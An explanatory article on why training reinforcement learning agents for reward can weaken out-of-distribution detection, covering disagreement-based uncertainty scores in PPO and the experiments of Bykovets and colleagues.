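# Trade-offs between task reward and out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning agents, and Pareto optimisation as a remedy

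## What does it mean for an agent to flag an unfamiliar state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robot hands and steer stratospheric balloons. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard algorithms return an action for any input, even one unlike anything in the agent's training, and give no warning. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a warning by scoring each state and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm triggers a fallback, in which the agent stops, asks a person for help or hands over to a safer controller.

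Anyone who deploys such an agent wants it to earn high reward and flag unfamiliar states reliably. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) found that these two aims can conflict. They proposed treating them as a Pareto problem, which means searching for the best available compromises between two objectives instead of maximising one. Whether that works depends a good deal on what "unfamiliar" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

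### How the agent learns

Take a wheeled robot that has to cross a storeroom to its charging dock. Its state is the list of numbers that describes one moment: position, heading, speed, distance to the nearest crate. Its action is a pair of wheel speeds. After each action the robot arrives in a new state and receives a reward, say −1 for every step and +20 for docking. The return is the total reward the robot collects in an episode, which here is one trip across the room. Docking in 8 steps gives a return of 12, and docking in 15 gives 5. Training algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so what they maximise is the expected value of

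G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The policy maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the robot keeps following its current policy. A spot two steps from the dock has a higher value than a spot behind a stack of crates, but these values also depend on the policy, and a clumsy one lowers the value of every spot in the room.

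An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks (or two outputs of one network) together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. After the robot has tried some actions, the algorithm calculates the advantage A of each, which is how much better the result was than the critic's estimate. It then changes the actor to increase the average of log π(a|s) · A, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. This makes actions that did better than the estimate more likely and actions that did worse less likely. The algorithm also moves the critic's estimates towards the returns that the robot collected.

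Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Bykovets and colleagues studied, discourages large changes to the policy based on a single batch of experience. Suppose the actor gives "turn left" a probability of 0.30. With a limit of 10%, raising that probability above 0.33 using one batch brings no further gain in the objective. Bykovets and colleagues set the limit between 10% and 30%, depending on the task.

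PPO trains on-policy, meaning the agent learns only from data that its current policy has just produced. For one simulated running robot, Bykovets and colleagues ran 8 copies of the environment for 512 steps each, made 20 passes over the resulting 4,096 steps (about 0.4% of the run's million steps), and then collected a new batch. Off-policy algorithms store old experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a simulated moon lander this way for 210,000 steps with a buffer that held 100,000, so at the end the network was still learning from experience gathered almost half a run earlier. In offline learning, the agent does not act during training and learns from a fixed dataset that someone else recorded.

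### Which states are familiar

It is fairly clear what makes an input unfamiliar to an image classifier. The training set is fixed, anyone can inspect it, and a new photograph is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the training photographs. The classifier also has no influence on which photograph it gets next.

Each action an agent takes changes the next state, so the policy helps to produce its own future inputs, as Mittag and colleagues stress. One unfamiliar state can therefore lead to others. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot that drives into a shelf because someone has moved the shelf. Products fall, block the way and damage the robot, which now faces a scene that its own action created. The states an agent encounters also depend on its task. Haider and colleagues note that a robot arm that throws boxes passes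 through quite different states from one that picks them up, even when the room is the same.

The set of familiar states also changes during training. Early on, the storeroom robot wanders into every corner. Later it drives straight to the dock, and its new data no longer includes the corners. Neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, so a corner that the robot visited a thousand times in the first hour may be unfamiliar to the finished policy.

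Bykovets and colleagues conclude that the ID set depends on the kind of training. An offline agent trains repeatedly on the same good and bad trajectories, so it can give consistent estimates even for poor states, and its ID set is wide. An off-policy agent's ID set mixes current and outdated states. For an on-policy agent, they count only a narrow band of states along the paths of the active policy. This is a reasoned and plausible assumption about where the networks remain accurate, though how quickly forgetting sets in surely varies from task to task. Even a wide ID set doesn't guarantee safety, because an offline agent's learned policy may choose actions that lead to states its dataset barely covers, and this gap shows up only once the agent is running.

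There is no agreed definition of an OOD state for an agent, even once the training method is settled. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, attribute this to the number of things that can go wrong independently.

Under the simplest definition, an agent flags a state as unfamiliar if it met that state too rarely in training. For example, a robot might reach a corner of a storeroom that it rarely visited in training, even though the storeroom itself hasn't changed. Haider and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which every state the agent did not encounter in training is unknown. This allows firm guarantees but leaves no room for generalisation, and a robot with continuous position readings would almost never see a known state. Looser versions measure the distance to the nearest training state,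 but raw numerical distance is a crude guide. A path with exactly the usual shape, shifted a metre sideways, can score as stranger than a path that stays close to the usual one but zigzags wildly.

Other researchers define OOD by changed dynamics. If someone waxes the storeroom floor, every position and speed still looks ordinary, but the same wheel command produces a longer slide. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls this a semantic anomaly, as opposed to a sensory anomaly, such as a smudged lens, which changes only what the agent observes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five mechanisms that can change: where episodes start, how states turn into observations, how hardware and software execute the policy,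 how the environment responds to actions, and how it assigns reward. Under this definition, a distributional shift requires a change in at least one of these, so an agent that reaches new parts of the room only because of what it has learned has not undergone one.

The two definitions can give different answers for the same robot. The forgotten corner is unfamiliar without any shift, while the waxed floor is a shift that at first contains no unfamiliar state. Prashant and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates cannot detect changed dynamics. That seems too strong in general, because most agents soon reach new postures and speeds under altered physics. Bykovets and colleagues rely on this when they change gravity or friction to generate OOD states. But some changes are hidden at first. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. After the change, it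 starts there 30% of the time, but its camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows "left" in 70% of starts. No single observation reveals the change until the agent moves.

Under another definition, the agent flags states it cannot handle, whether or not they are novel. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), who work on classifiers, argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it catches. They call the target of detection "out-of-model-scope". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this is distinct from OOD because a model may handle some OOD inputs well and fail on some ID ones.

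Haider and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how much the definitions can differ. Under training conditions, the arm moved a box to its target in 99 of 100 episodes. It succeeded in 89 when the box was close to the table's edge, in 82 when the box was twenty times heavier, and in 14 when the box was doubled in every dimension. The three altered conditions all lie outside the arm's training, yet in most of the edge-of-table episodes an alarm would have interrupted a robot that was about to succeed. A novelty detector would also not be expected to flag the one failure under training conditions.

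The coping definition is probably the closest to what an operator cares about, but it is also the hardest to apply to agents. A classifier's answer is immediately right or wrong, whereas an agent's mistake may show up many steps later, and for most states nobody can say which action was correct. The set of states an agent can handle also grows as its policy improves, so a state that should be flagged now may not need to be flagged later.

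In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish inputs outside what a model has learned from inputs outside the conditions its designers intended. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the intended conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the model may not have learned it if it hardly appears in the training images. More training data would be the natural answer for the rare European sign, but not for the Chinese one.

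Bykovets and colleagues call a state in-distribution if it resembles those the trained policy visited along its trajectories, and out-of-distribution otherwise. This is mostly the first definition, with changed physics as one way to produce out-of-distribution states.

### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be uncertain even in a familiar state. Suppose one patch of the storeroom floor is oily, and the robot's wheels slip there on half of all crossings. Even after ten thousand crossings, the robot can't predict whether they will slip on the next one. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The robot has never entered the back room, so its networks have not learned from any data there, and enough visits would remove this uncertainty.

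Epistemic uncertainty looks like the right quantity for flagging unfamiliar states because it tends to be high where training data are thin. Nasvytis and colleagues trace the first practical OOD detector for reinforcement learning to this reasoning. But Prashant and colleagues also count a state as OOD when its outcomes are highly random, however often the agent has been in it. Bykovets and colleagues write that OOD detection aims mostly at aleatoric uncertainty, the reverse of the usual view, though they add that they do not try to separate the two kinds and that their scores can stand for total uncertainty. Their scores measure disagreement between networks, which normally tracks epistemic uncertainty. Four well-trained critics should agree on the oily patch, because they should all arrive at about the same average return, slips included.

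### Scores from disagreement

Such scores compare the outputs of several sub-models for the same input. Each sub-model is either a separate network or a masked version of a single network. Where training data is plentiful, the sub-models should give similar outputs. Elsewhere, training has not made their outputs agree, so they may differ widely.

The most direct way to get sub-models is to train an ensemble of separate networks from different random starting points. An ensemble tends to give good uncertainty estimates in image classification, but it takes several times as much training and memory. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, a random mask switches off some units at every step. At decision time, the program runs the network several times with a new random mask each time, which gives several answers. Monte Carlo dropconnect does the same with individual connections,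 setting random weights to zero instead of switching off whole units.

Dropout takes little compute, but its outputs tend to be too similar. In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the constant redrawing of masks. Any unit may be active alongside any other, so training pushes every combination towards the same output, and the spread between outputs understates the real uncertainty.

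Their alternative, Masksembles, draws a small set of masks once and keeps it. Three numbers describe the set: the number of masks N, the number of units M that each mask leaves on, and a scale S. A layer has about M × S units, and each mask keeps M of them at random. The setting that matters most is how far the masks overlap, measured as the units two masks share divided by the units that either one uses. Two random masks share about M/S units, and together they cover 2M − M/S, so

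overlap ≈ (M/S) / (2M − M/S) = 1 / (2S − 1)

which depends on S alone. At S = 1 all masks are the same, the sub-models are one network, and they can never disagree. As S grows the overlap falls towards zero and the sub-models come to resemble a true ensemble. Letting N grow without limit, so that no mask ever appears twice, gives back Monte Carlo dropout.

Lower overlap has a drawback if the network has to stay the same size, because each sub-model gets fewer units. The approximate calculation for a layer of 240 units is as follows.

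| Scale S | Units in each sub-model | Overlap between masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 160 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.20 |

Durasov and colleagues tested Masksembles on a standard set of small photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs and four sub-models for each method. Masksembles separated the two sets as well as an ensemble did, with a ROC-AUC (a measure of ranking quality, explained below) of 0.94, slightly above dropout's 0.92. It trained in 16 minutes, while the ensemble took 40. However, these were classifiers, whose sub-models all learn from one fixed dataset, an advantage that on-policy agents do not have.

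Bykovets and colleagues carried all four methods over to PPO. Because an actor-critic agent has two outputs, it offers two scores. With k sub-models and an action made of n numbers, policy uncertainty in state s is the standard deviation of each number across the sub-models, averaged over the n numbers:

policy uncertainty(s) = (1/n) · Σⱼ std(aⱼ¹(s), aⱼ²(s), …, aⱼᵏ(s))

Here aⱼ¹(s) is what the first sub-model's actor gives for the j-th number, such as the speed of the left wheel. If the agent picks from a list of separate actions instead, the same formula applies to the raw score that the network gives each action before it turns the scores into probabilities. Value uncertainty is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates:

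value uncertainty(s) = std(V¹(s), V²(s), …, Vᵏ(s))

Suppose four sub-models process an observation of a familiar stretch of floor. Their outputs for the left wheel are 0.48, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and for the right wheel 0.39, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Policy uncertainty is the mean of the two standard deviations, 0.015. In the unfamiliar back room, the outputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for the left wheel and 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 for the right, and policy uncertainty rises to 0.35. The critics' estimates might be 6.9, 6.9, 7.1 and 7.1 for the familiar spot and 2, 2, 8 and 8 for the back room, giving value uncertainties of 0.1 and 3. Value uncertainty is measured in units of return, so a threshold set for one task doesn't apply to another.

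The spread of the action probabilities, which many classifier monitors use, is a simpler score but suits agents badly. A robot facing a pillar in the middle of its path may give "left" and "right" 50% each because both are equally good, not because it is uncertain. PPO's objective also commonly includes a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so the spread partly reflects how large a bonus the engineer chose.

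Both disagreement formulas rely on the sub-models agreeing in states covered by their training and disagreeing elsewhere, because neither formula measures novelty directly. The score will therefore be low in an unfamiliar state if all four sub-models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and high in familiar states if the sub-models never fully converged.

### From scores to alarms

Suppose a detector gives four ID states the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD states the scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.35, all four OOD states trigger the alarm. One ID state also triggers it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 in 4. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses two of the OOD states.

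In practice, an engineer has to choose the threshold without examples of the OOD states the agent will encounter. It is common to record scores under normal conditions and set the threshold at their 99th percentile, as Haider and colleagues do. With the resulting false-alarm rate of 1%, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds on average. Müller and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, where the people in charge stop responding to alarms.

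The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD state scores higher than a random ID state. The example has four OOD and four ID states, which make 16 pairs. The OOD states at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than three ID states, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all four. The OOD state therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, giving an ROC-AUC of 0.875. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, a detector that adds up small deviations over time averaged 0.495 across nine kinds of fault, no better than guessing.

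A ROC-AUC clearly below 0.5 is worse than random guessing, because the detector tends to rank OOD states as more familiar than ordinary ones. If the four OOD states had scored 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, they would have scored higher than the ordinary state in only 6 of the 16 pairs, for a ROC-AUC of 0.375. This could happen if an extreme input drives every sub-model to the same extreme output. Such a detector still carries information, since reversing its score would give 0.625, but an engineer needs OOD examples to discover that the score needs reversing.

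A detector with a fairly good ROC-AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. In Haider and colleagues' test with the heavy box, a detector built outside the policy reached 0.78, but when set to catch 95% of the OOD steps, it also flagged 87% of the normal ones. ROC-AUC also depends on which OOD states the tester chose. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, the best score was 0.999 when the fault was random noise on the lander's sensors, but 0.636 when the fault changed the lander's motion only while its main engine fired.

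## Why can training for reward weaken detection?

The conflict that Bykovets and colleagues describe contains two separate claims. The first is that raising an agent's return makes its OOD detection worse. The second is that giving an agent a means of detection, such as masks or extra networks, lowers its return. A researcher could test the first claim by measuring one agent's detection as its return rises during training, and the second by comparing the returns of agents trained with and without the added components. Either effect could occur without the other, and the remedies differ. For instance, better-designed masks would do little for an agent whose detection declines simply because it has become good at its task.

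### Four sub-models and one buffer

The best-supported mechanism concerns how adding detection can interfere with training for reward. Disagreement between sub-models is informative only if the sub-models differ from one another. Bykovets and colleagues argue that this requirement conflicts with on-policy training, which works well only if each policy learns from data close to its own behaviour.

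In their setup, eight copies of the environment run in parallel. Sub-model 1 chooses the actions in copies 1 and 2, sub-model 2 in copies 3 and 4, and so on. All four sub-models write their experience to one shared buffer, and PPO uses the whole buffer to update each of them, so only a quarter of the data each sub-model learns from is its own. This hardly matters while the four behave alike, but as their behaviour diverges, the other three-quarters increasingly records actions that the sub-model would not take.

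PPO compares old and new behaviour through a ratio r, which is the probability of a recorded action under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For each recorded action with advantage A, PPO maximises

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. An ε of 0.1 is the 10% limit described earlier. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, the formula ignores a change in r only when the change would improve the objective. In ordinary PPO, r starts at exactly 1 for every action, because the policy that PPO is about to update is also the one that acted.

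With a shared buffer, r can be far from 1 before any update. The invented numbers below illustrate this, assuming the buffer stores the probability given by the sub-model that acted. Sub-model 1 gave "turn left" a probability of 0.50 and turned left. The last two columns show how strongly this record pushes each sub-model towards or away from turning left in that state, depending on whether the turn went better (A = +1) or worse (A = −1) than expected.

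| Sub-model | Probability of "left" | Ratio r | Push if A = +1 | Push if A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (acted) | 0.50 | 1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.04 | +1.04 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0 | −1.60 |

Sub-model 2 behaves much like sub-model 1 and learns almost normally. Sub-model 3 rarely turns left, so it has the most to gain from a record of a good left turn, yet it receives only a fifth of the usual update. Part of this reduction is a legitimate correction, since sub-model 1 turns left five times as often as sub-model 3 would and its records over-represent left turns. This correction does not explain the zeros, which occur because clipping discards the record altogether. Clipping also does not bring the sub-models back together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits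 the incentive to move further away but does not limit the ratio itself.

Small differences between sub-models add up quickly when an action consists of several numbers. Suppose a robot has six motors, and two sub-models' average commands for each motor differ by one standard deviation of the random variation in PPO's actions. At the acting sub-model's average command, the other sub-model's ratio is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 per motor, or about 0.05 for all six together. The record then has almost no effect on the other sub-model, even though most people would call the two fairly similar.

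The ratio also corrects only for the choice of a single action. The rewards that followed came from sub-model 1's later actions, so the shared data train all four critics towards returns from a mixture of policies. This makes the critics more alike, which keeps their outputs comparable but leaves less disagreement to measure.

Training the sub-models separately avoids the shared data, but each network then learns its own way of doing the task, so the networks disagree even in states that all of them handle well. If one passes a pillar on the left and another on the right, averaging their actions steers the agent into it. Bykovets and colleagues saw something like this with a simulated swimmer, whose separately trained networks earned a reward of about 171 when one acted alone and 0.4 when their outputs were averaged.

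Bykovets and colleagues hypothesise that the shared buffer made their ensembles learn poorly, but they did not isolate it from other causes. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment to isolate this effect in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, though with off-policy algorithms. They trained ensembles of ten agents that shared a replay buffer, each producing a tenth of the data. In most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks, the individual members earned less reward than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data.

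To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained agents in pairs. One agent did 90% of the acting and the other 10%, and both learned from identical batches. The agent that acted less did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between ensemble members and agents trained alone. Since both agents had the same data, the difference must come from how much of it each had generated. In four of the games, Lin and colleagues also made the ensemble members more alike, by using fewer of them or letting them share layers. The members' returns rose and their votes became less varied, which is the trade-off that Bykovets and colleagues describe.

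This is good evidence that diversity can reduce return, and the effect is probably stronger in PPO, which was not designed to learn from other policies' data. But voting or averaging often made up for the weaker members, and Lin and colleagues reduced the drop in return by also training each member to predict the others' value functions. They did not measure OOD detection, so their results don't show how much making the members more alike weakens detection.

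Ensembles can also detect well in other settings. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three uncertainty methods under altered physics and corrupted observations, and ensembles performed best. Bykovets and colleagues classify this as work on Q-learning, an off-policy method. The weakness of ensembles in their own study therefore seems to come from combining ensembles with PPO.

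### The avoidable cost of dropout

Dropout creates a similar mismatch inside a single network. PPO chooses an action with one random mask, then calculates the ratio for that action with another. Suppose the first mask gives "left" a probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.35. The ratio is 0.7 even though the weights have not changed, and PPO treats the difference as if training had changed the policy.

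Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) fixed this in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* by saving each dropout mask with the action and reusing it for the update. The table shows how much of the return of an agent without dropout this recovered on three simulated walking and running robots.

| Robot | Share of units switched off | New mask at update | Saved mask |
|---|---|---|---|
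| HalfCheetah | 10% | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 50% | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Hopper | 10% | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Hopper | 50% | 0.31 | 1.08 |

At a low dropout rate, most of the lost return came from the mismatch, and removing the mismatch recovered it. At 50% dropout, two of the robots still lost about half their return, presumably because each masked network is smaller and noisier. Results on Atari games were less clear, and in one game saved masks did worse than new ones at 50%. Bykovets and colleagues drew a new mask for every prediction, so some of their dropout agents' loss in return may have been avoidable.

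Dropout, which is used as a component of detection, can even raise return. Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to move among pedestrians in three kinds of scene, with 15 runs for each method. PPO with dropout got a higher return than plain PPO in every scene it had trained on. In the scene where paths cross inside a circle, the average return rose from 2.17 to 3.91, and the robot reached its goal in 98% of episodes instead of 86%. They measured the uncertainty scores on new agents trained in a simpler scene, so these returns and the scores come from different agents. Adding a component for detection therefore lowers return with some methods and tasks, but not always.

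### Confidence as a warning signal

The evidence that rising return itself harms detection is thinner, and the closest thing to a direct test uses the policy's entropy as the score. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities:

H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

With four actions, a policy that gives each a 25% probability has an entropy of 1.39, and one that gives a single action 97% and the others 1% each has 0.17. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) reasoned that good behaviour is mostly non-random, so training should lower the entropy in familiar states and leave it high elsewhere. If so, detection should improve as the agent learns.

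Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Each agent trained on four levels, and the OOD states came from other levels. Eight of the 40 agents reached the maximum return, and the researchers compared two snapshots of each, one after the first of 150 updates and one after the last. The median ROC-AUC was 0.74 for the early policies and 0.63 for the fully trained ones, whose individual results ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. Entropy fell during training as predicted, but detection got worse.

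This supports the claim that training for return can weaken detection, at least for this score, but the evidence comes from only eight successful agents in one game, at two points in training. The cause is also unclear. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the picture and later concentrates on those that matter for reward, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the trained agents may have learned to handle pits and enemies on any level and been rightly confident on new ones, which would make the drop a side effect of generalisation.

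Entropy also shares the weaknesses of action probabilities described earlier. Two equally good actions at 49% each give an entropy of 0.79, far above the 0.17 of the confident policy. The entropy bonus can have just as large an effect. In an idealised problem with a single state, the policy that maximises average advantage plus β times entropy is

π(a) ∝ e^(A(a)/β)

Bykovets and colleagues set β to 0.01 for three Atari games and to 0.2 for a fourth. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, the formula gives it a probability of more than 99.99% when β is 0.01 and 62% when β is 0.2. The difference in value is the same in both cases, so the higher probability doesn't reflect better knowledge of which action is better. Bykovets and colleagues also tried entropy as a detection score on these games, and it did no better than guessing.

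For robots with continuous actions, standard PPO makes entropy useless for this purpose. The actor sets the average of each command according to the state, but Flögel and colleagues note that the variance σ² around that average is a separate parameter that does not depend on what the robot observes. The entropy of such a policy is

H = ½ · Σⱼ log(2πe · σⱼ²)

which contains no s at all. Every state gets the same score, and the ROC-AUC is 0.5 by construction.

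Flögel and colleagues made the action variance in PPO depend on the observation, so that it could indicate uncertainty, but this at first lowered return. In scenes with randomly placed starts and goals, plain PPO reached the goal in 80% of episodes and the changed version in none, because the variance could grow so large that the robot acted almost at random. An extra penalty on large variances raised success to 60%, and adding dropout raised it to 99%.

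### Overconfidence on extreme inputs

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and its outputs are linear functions of the input within each region. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. There, the gap between the scores of any two actions usually grows linearly as the input moves farther.

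Suppose two actions have scores of 2d and d at distance d. The first action gets a probability of 73% at d = 1 and more than 99.99% at d = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved more generally that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input moves farther out in almost any direction.

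Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, say the theorem also implies that PPO policies with ReLU networks are overconfident in extreme states. They did not test PPO, however, and the theorem fits PPO's usual setups poorly because it requires both ReLU units and unbounded inputs. In the common PPO settings that Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) adopted in *No Representation, No Trust*, the networks for Atari images use ReLU units, but their inputs are pixel values, which have fixed limits. The networks for simulated robots take unbounded inputs but use tanh units, whose outputs level off.

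Scores based on disagreement should also behave differently from confidence. If several ReLU networks extrapolate linearly with different slopes, the spread between their raw outputs and the resulting alarm score both grow with distance. This growth isn't guaranteed, because the slopes may be nearly equal, and Charpentier and colleagues caution that neither dropout nor an ensemble of limited size guarantees reliable results on extreme inputs.

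Overconfidence far from the data is not evidence of a trade-off. The theorem holds for poorly trained networks as well as good ones, so it doesn't show whether increasing return worsens the problem. Classifiers can also avoid the problem while keeping similar accuracy on their original task, as Hein and colleagues showed by training theirs to give low confidence on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an output class designed to dominate far from the data prevents this overconfidence altogether.

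### Features that do not affect reward

Suppose every floor in the storeroom robot's training was dry. A wet floor has a sheen, but the robot never encountered one, so recognising sheen could not have earned it any reward. If training discards this feature, the robot's return stays the same, but the network then produces the same internal features on a wet floor as on a dry one. Any detection score calculated from those features is also the same.

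Some unfamiliar inputs end up with the same features as familiar ones, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), a paper on classifiers, calls feature collapse. An ensemble offers some protection because each network has its own features, and all of them would have to lose the detail that distinguishes the unfamiliar input. Sub-models that share most of one network offer less protection.

The theory is most developed for classifiers. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, analysed networks that train on images of a single kind, such as X-rays. They modelled training as minimising

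I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where x is the image, z the network's internal representation and y the label. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The network should thus keep what predicts the label and compress away the rest. All the training images are X-rays, so the features that mark an image as an X-ray don't help to tell one disease from another. Yang and colleagues proved that the best representation under this objective retains no information about them.

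In their experiments, classifiers trained on medical images had trouble recognising even handwritten digits as foreign, with a false-positive rate of 53% at a true-positive rate of 95%. Across their tests with inputs of a different kind, a network fine-tuned on the narrow task had a false-positive rate of 39%, while a general-purpose network without fine-tuning had 0.9%. But the general-purpose network's rate was 80% on unfamiliar classes of the same kind of image, because it lacked the specialised features.

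It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. PPO's objective contains no term for compression, and real networks compress only partly. Compression also doesn't always hurt detection in classifiers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites one team that found worse separation of OOD inputs when features had nearly collapsed onto a single point per class, and another that built a detector on this geometry.

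Researchers have measured how features shrink in agents, though not to study out-of-distribution detection. A common measure is feature rank, which Moalla and colleagues define as the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. During PPO training, the actor's feature rank fell in five of six Atari games and seven of eight robot setups. It fell faster when PPO made more passes over each batch.

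A similar loss occurs in value-based learning, where the agent learns the value of each action and picks the highest. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks trained on fixed Atari datasets ended up using only 20 to 100 of 512 available directions. They traced this to bootstrapping, in which a network learns from targets calculated partly by an earlier version of itself. The number of directions in use did not collapse when they used complete recorded returns as targets instead.

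Lower rank means the network represents more states in similar ways, which could plausibly weaken detection. But Kumar and colleagues found that return usually fell along with rank. In Moalla and colleagues' worst cases, nearly all units in the last hidden layer went dead, and the policy gave the same near-random action probabilities in every state. This made the agent useless, and it would do the same to a detector based on those probabilities. When Moalla and colleagues penalised rapid changes in the hidden layer, rank rose and return no longer collapsed in two games. In such cases, return and detection may not trade off, because the same fix might help both.

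A milder loss, in which the network drops only information the task does not need, would fit the claim that rising return weakens detection. Neither team measured OOD detection, and a limited search found no study of how falling feature rank affects it in agents. For now, the link is a reasonable argument supported by results from classifiers.

### What the return leaves out

All of this can happen because PPO maximises expected return, which has no term for detection. The policy affects the return only through the states it visits. If the storeroom robot never enters the back room, it earns a return of 12 for docking whether or not its four critics would agree there. Training therefore does not favour the version with the useful disagreement, or prevent an update from removing that disagreement.

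If the training objective does not include detection, it neither rewards nor penalises it. Detection could therefore improve or worsen as return rises, and a measured decline needs a further cause, such as lost features or confidence that extends to new states. Some rewards do discourage detection, for example when a language model loses points for answering "I don't know".

An engineer could make warnings count towards the return. If the robot loses 2 points for asking for help and 50 for crashing, asking gives a higher expected return whenever the chance of a crash is above 4%. The robot could then learn when to ask, but only from risky states that it meets in training, and those become familiar as it trains. Reward can't directly train the response to a state that never occurs in training, so an engineer still has to test the agent's detection on states held out of training.

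## What did the study that named the trade-off measure?

Bykovets and colleagues ran a test of this kind on PPO. They trained agents on eight simulated tasks, using plain PPO as a baseline and four versions with sub-models: Masksembles, dropout, dropconnect and an ensemble of separate networks. They measured each agent's average return and how well the disagreement among its sub-models separated familiar states from unfamiliar ones. They base their claim that the two aims conflict on these measurements and on the argument about shared data described above.

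### The tasks and the unfamiliar states

Four of the tasks involve robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Ant has four legs, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two, and Swimmer is a chain of three segments that wriggles through a fluid. The other four are the Atari games Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Berzerk and Space Invaders, in which the agent's only input is the screen image.

Every method used four sub-models, or four random samples in the case of dropout and dropconnect. During training, a single sub-model chose each action. After training, the robots acted on the average of the four outputs, and the sub-models voted on each action in the games. Bykovets and colleagues trained each kind of agent with three random seeds and averaged its return over ten episodes. They took most of the training settings from a public collection tuned for plain PPO, and this choice favours the baseline.

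The researchers collected about 2,000 familiar states for each agent by running its finished policy under normal conditions. To get unfamiliar states for the robots, they ran the same agent under altered physics. They lowered gravity to between 0.5 and 4 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8), set the friction coefficient between 0.1 and 50, and enlarged body parts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Each altered world combined a random selection of such changes. They discarded the first ten states of every altered episode because some effects of the new physics appeared only once the robot began to move.

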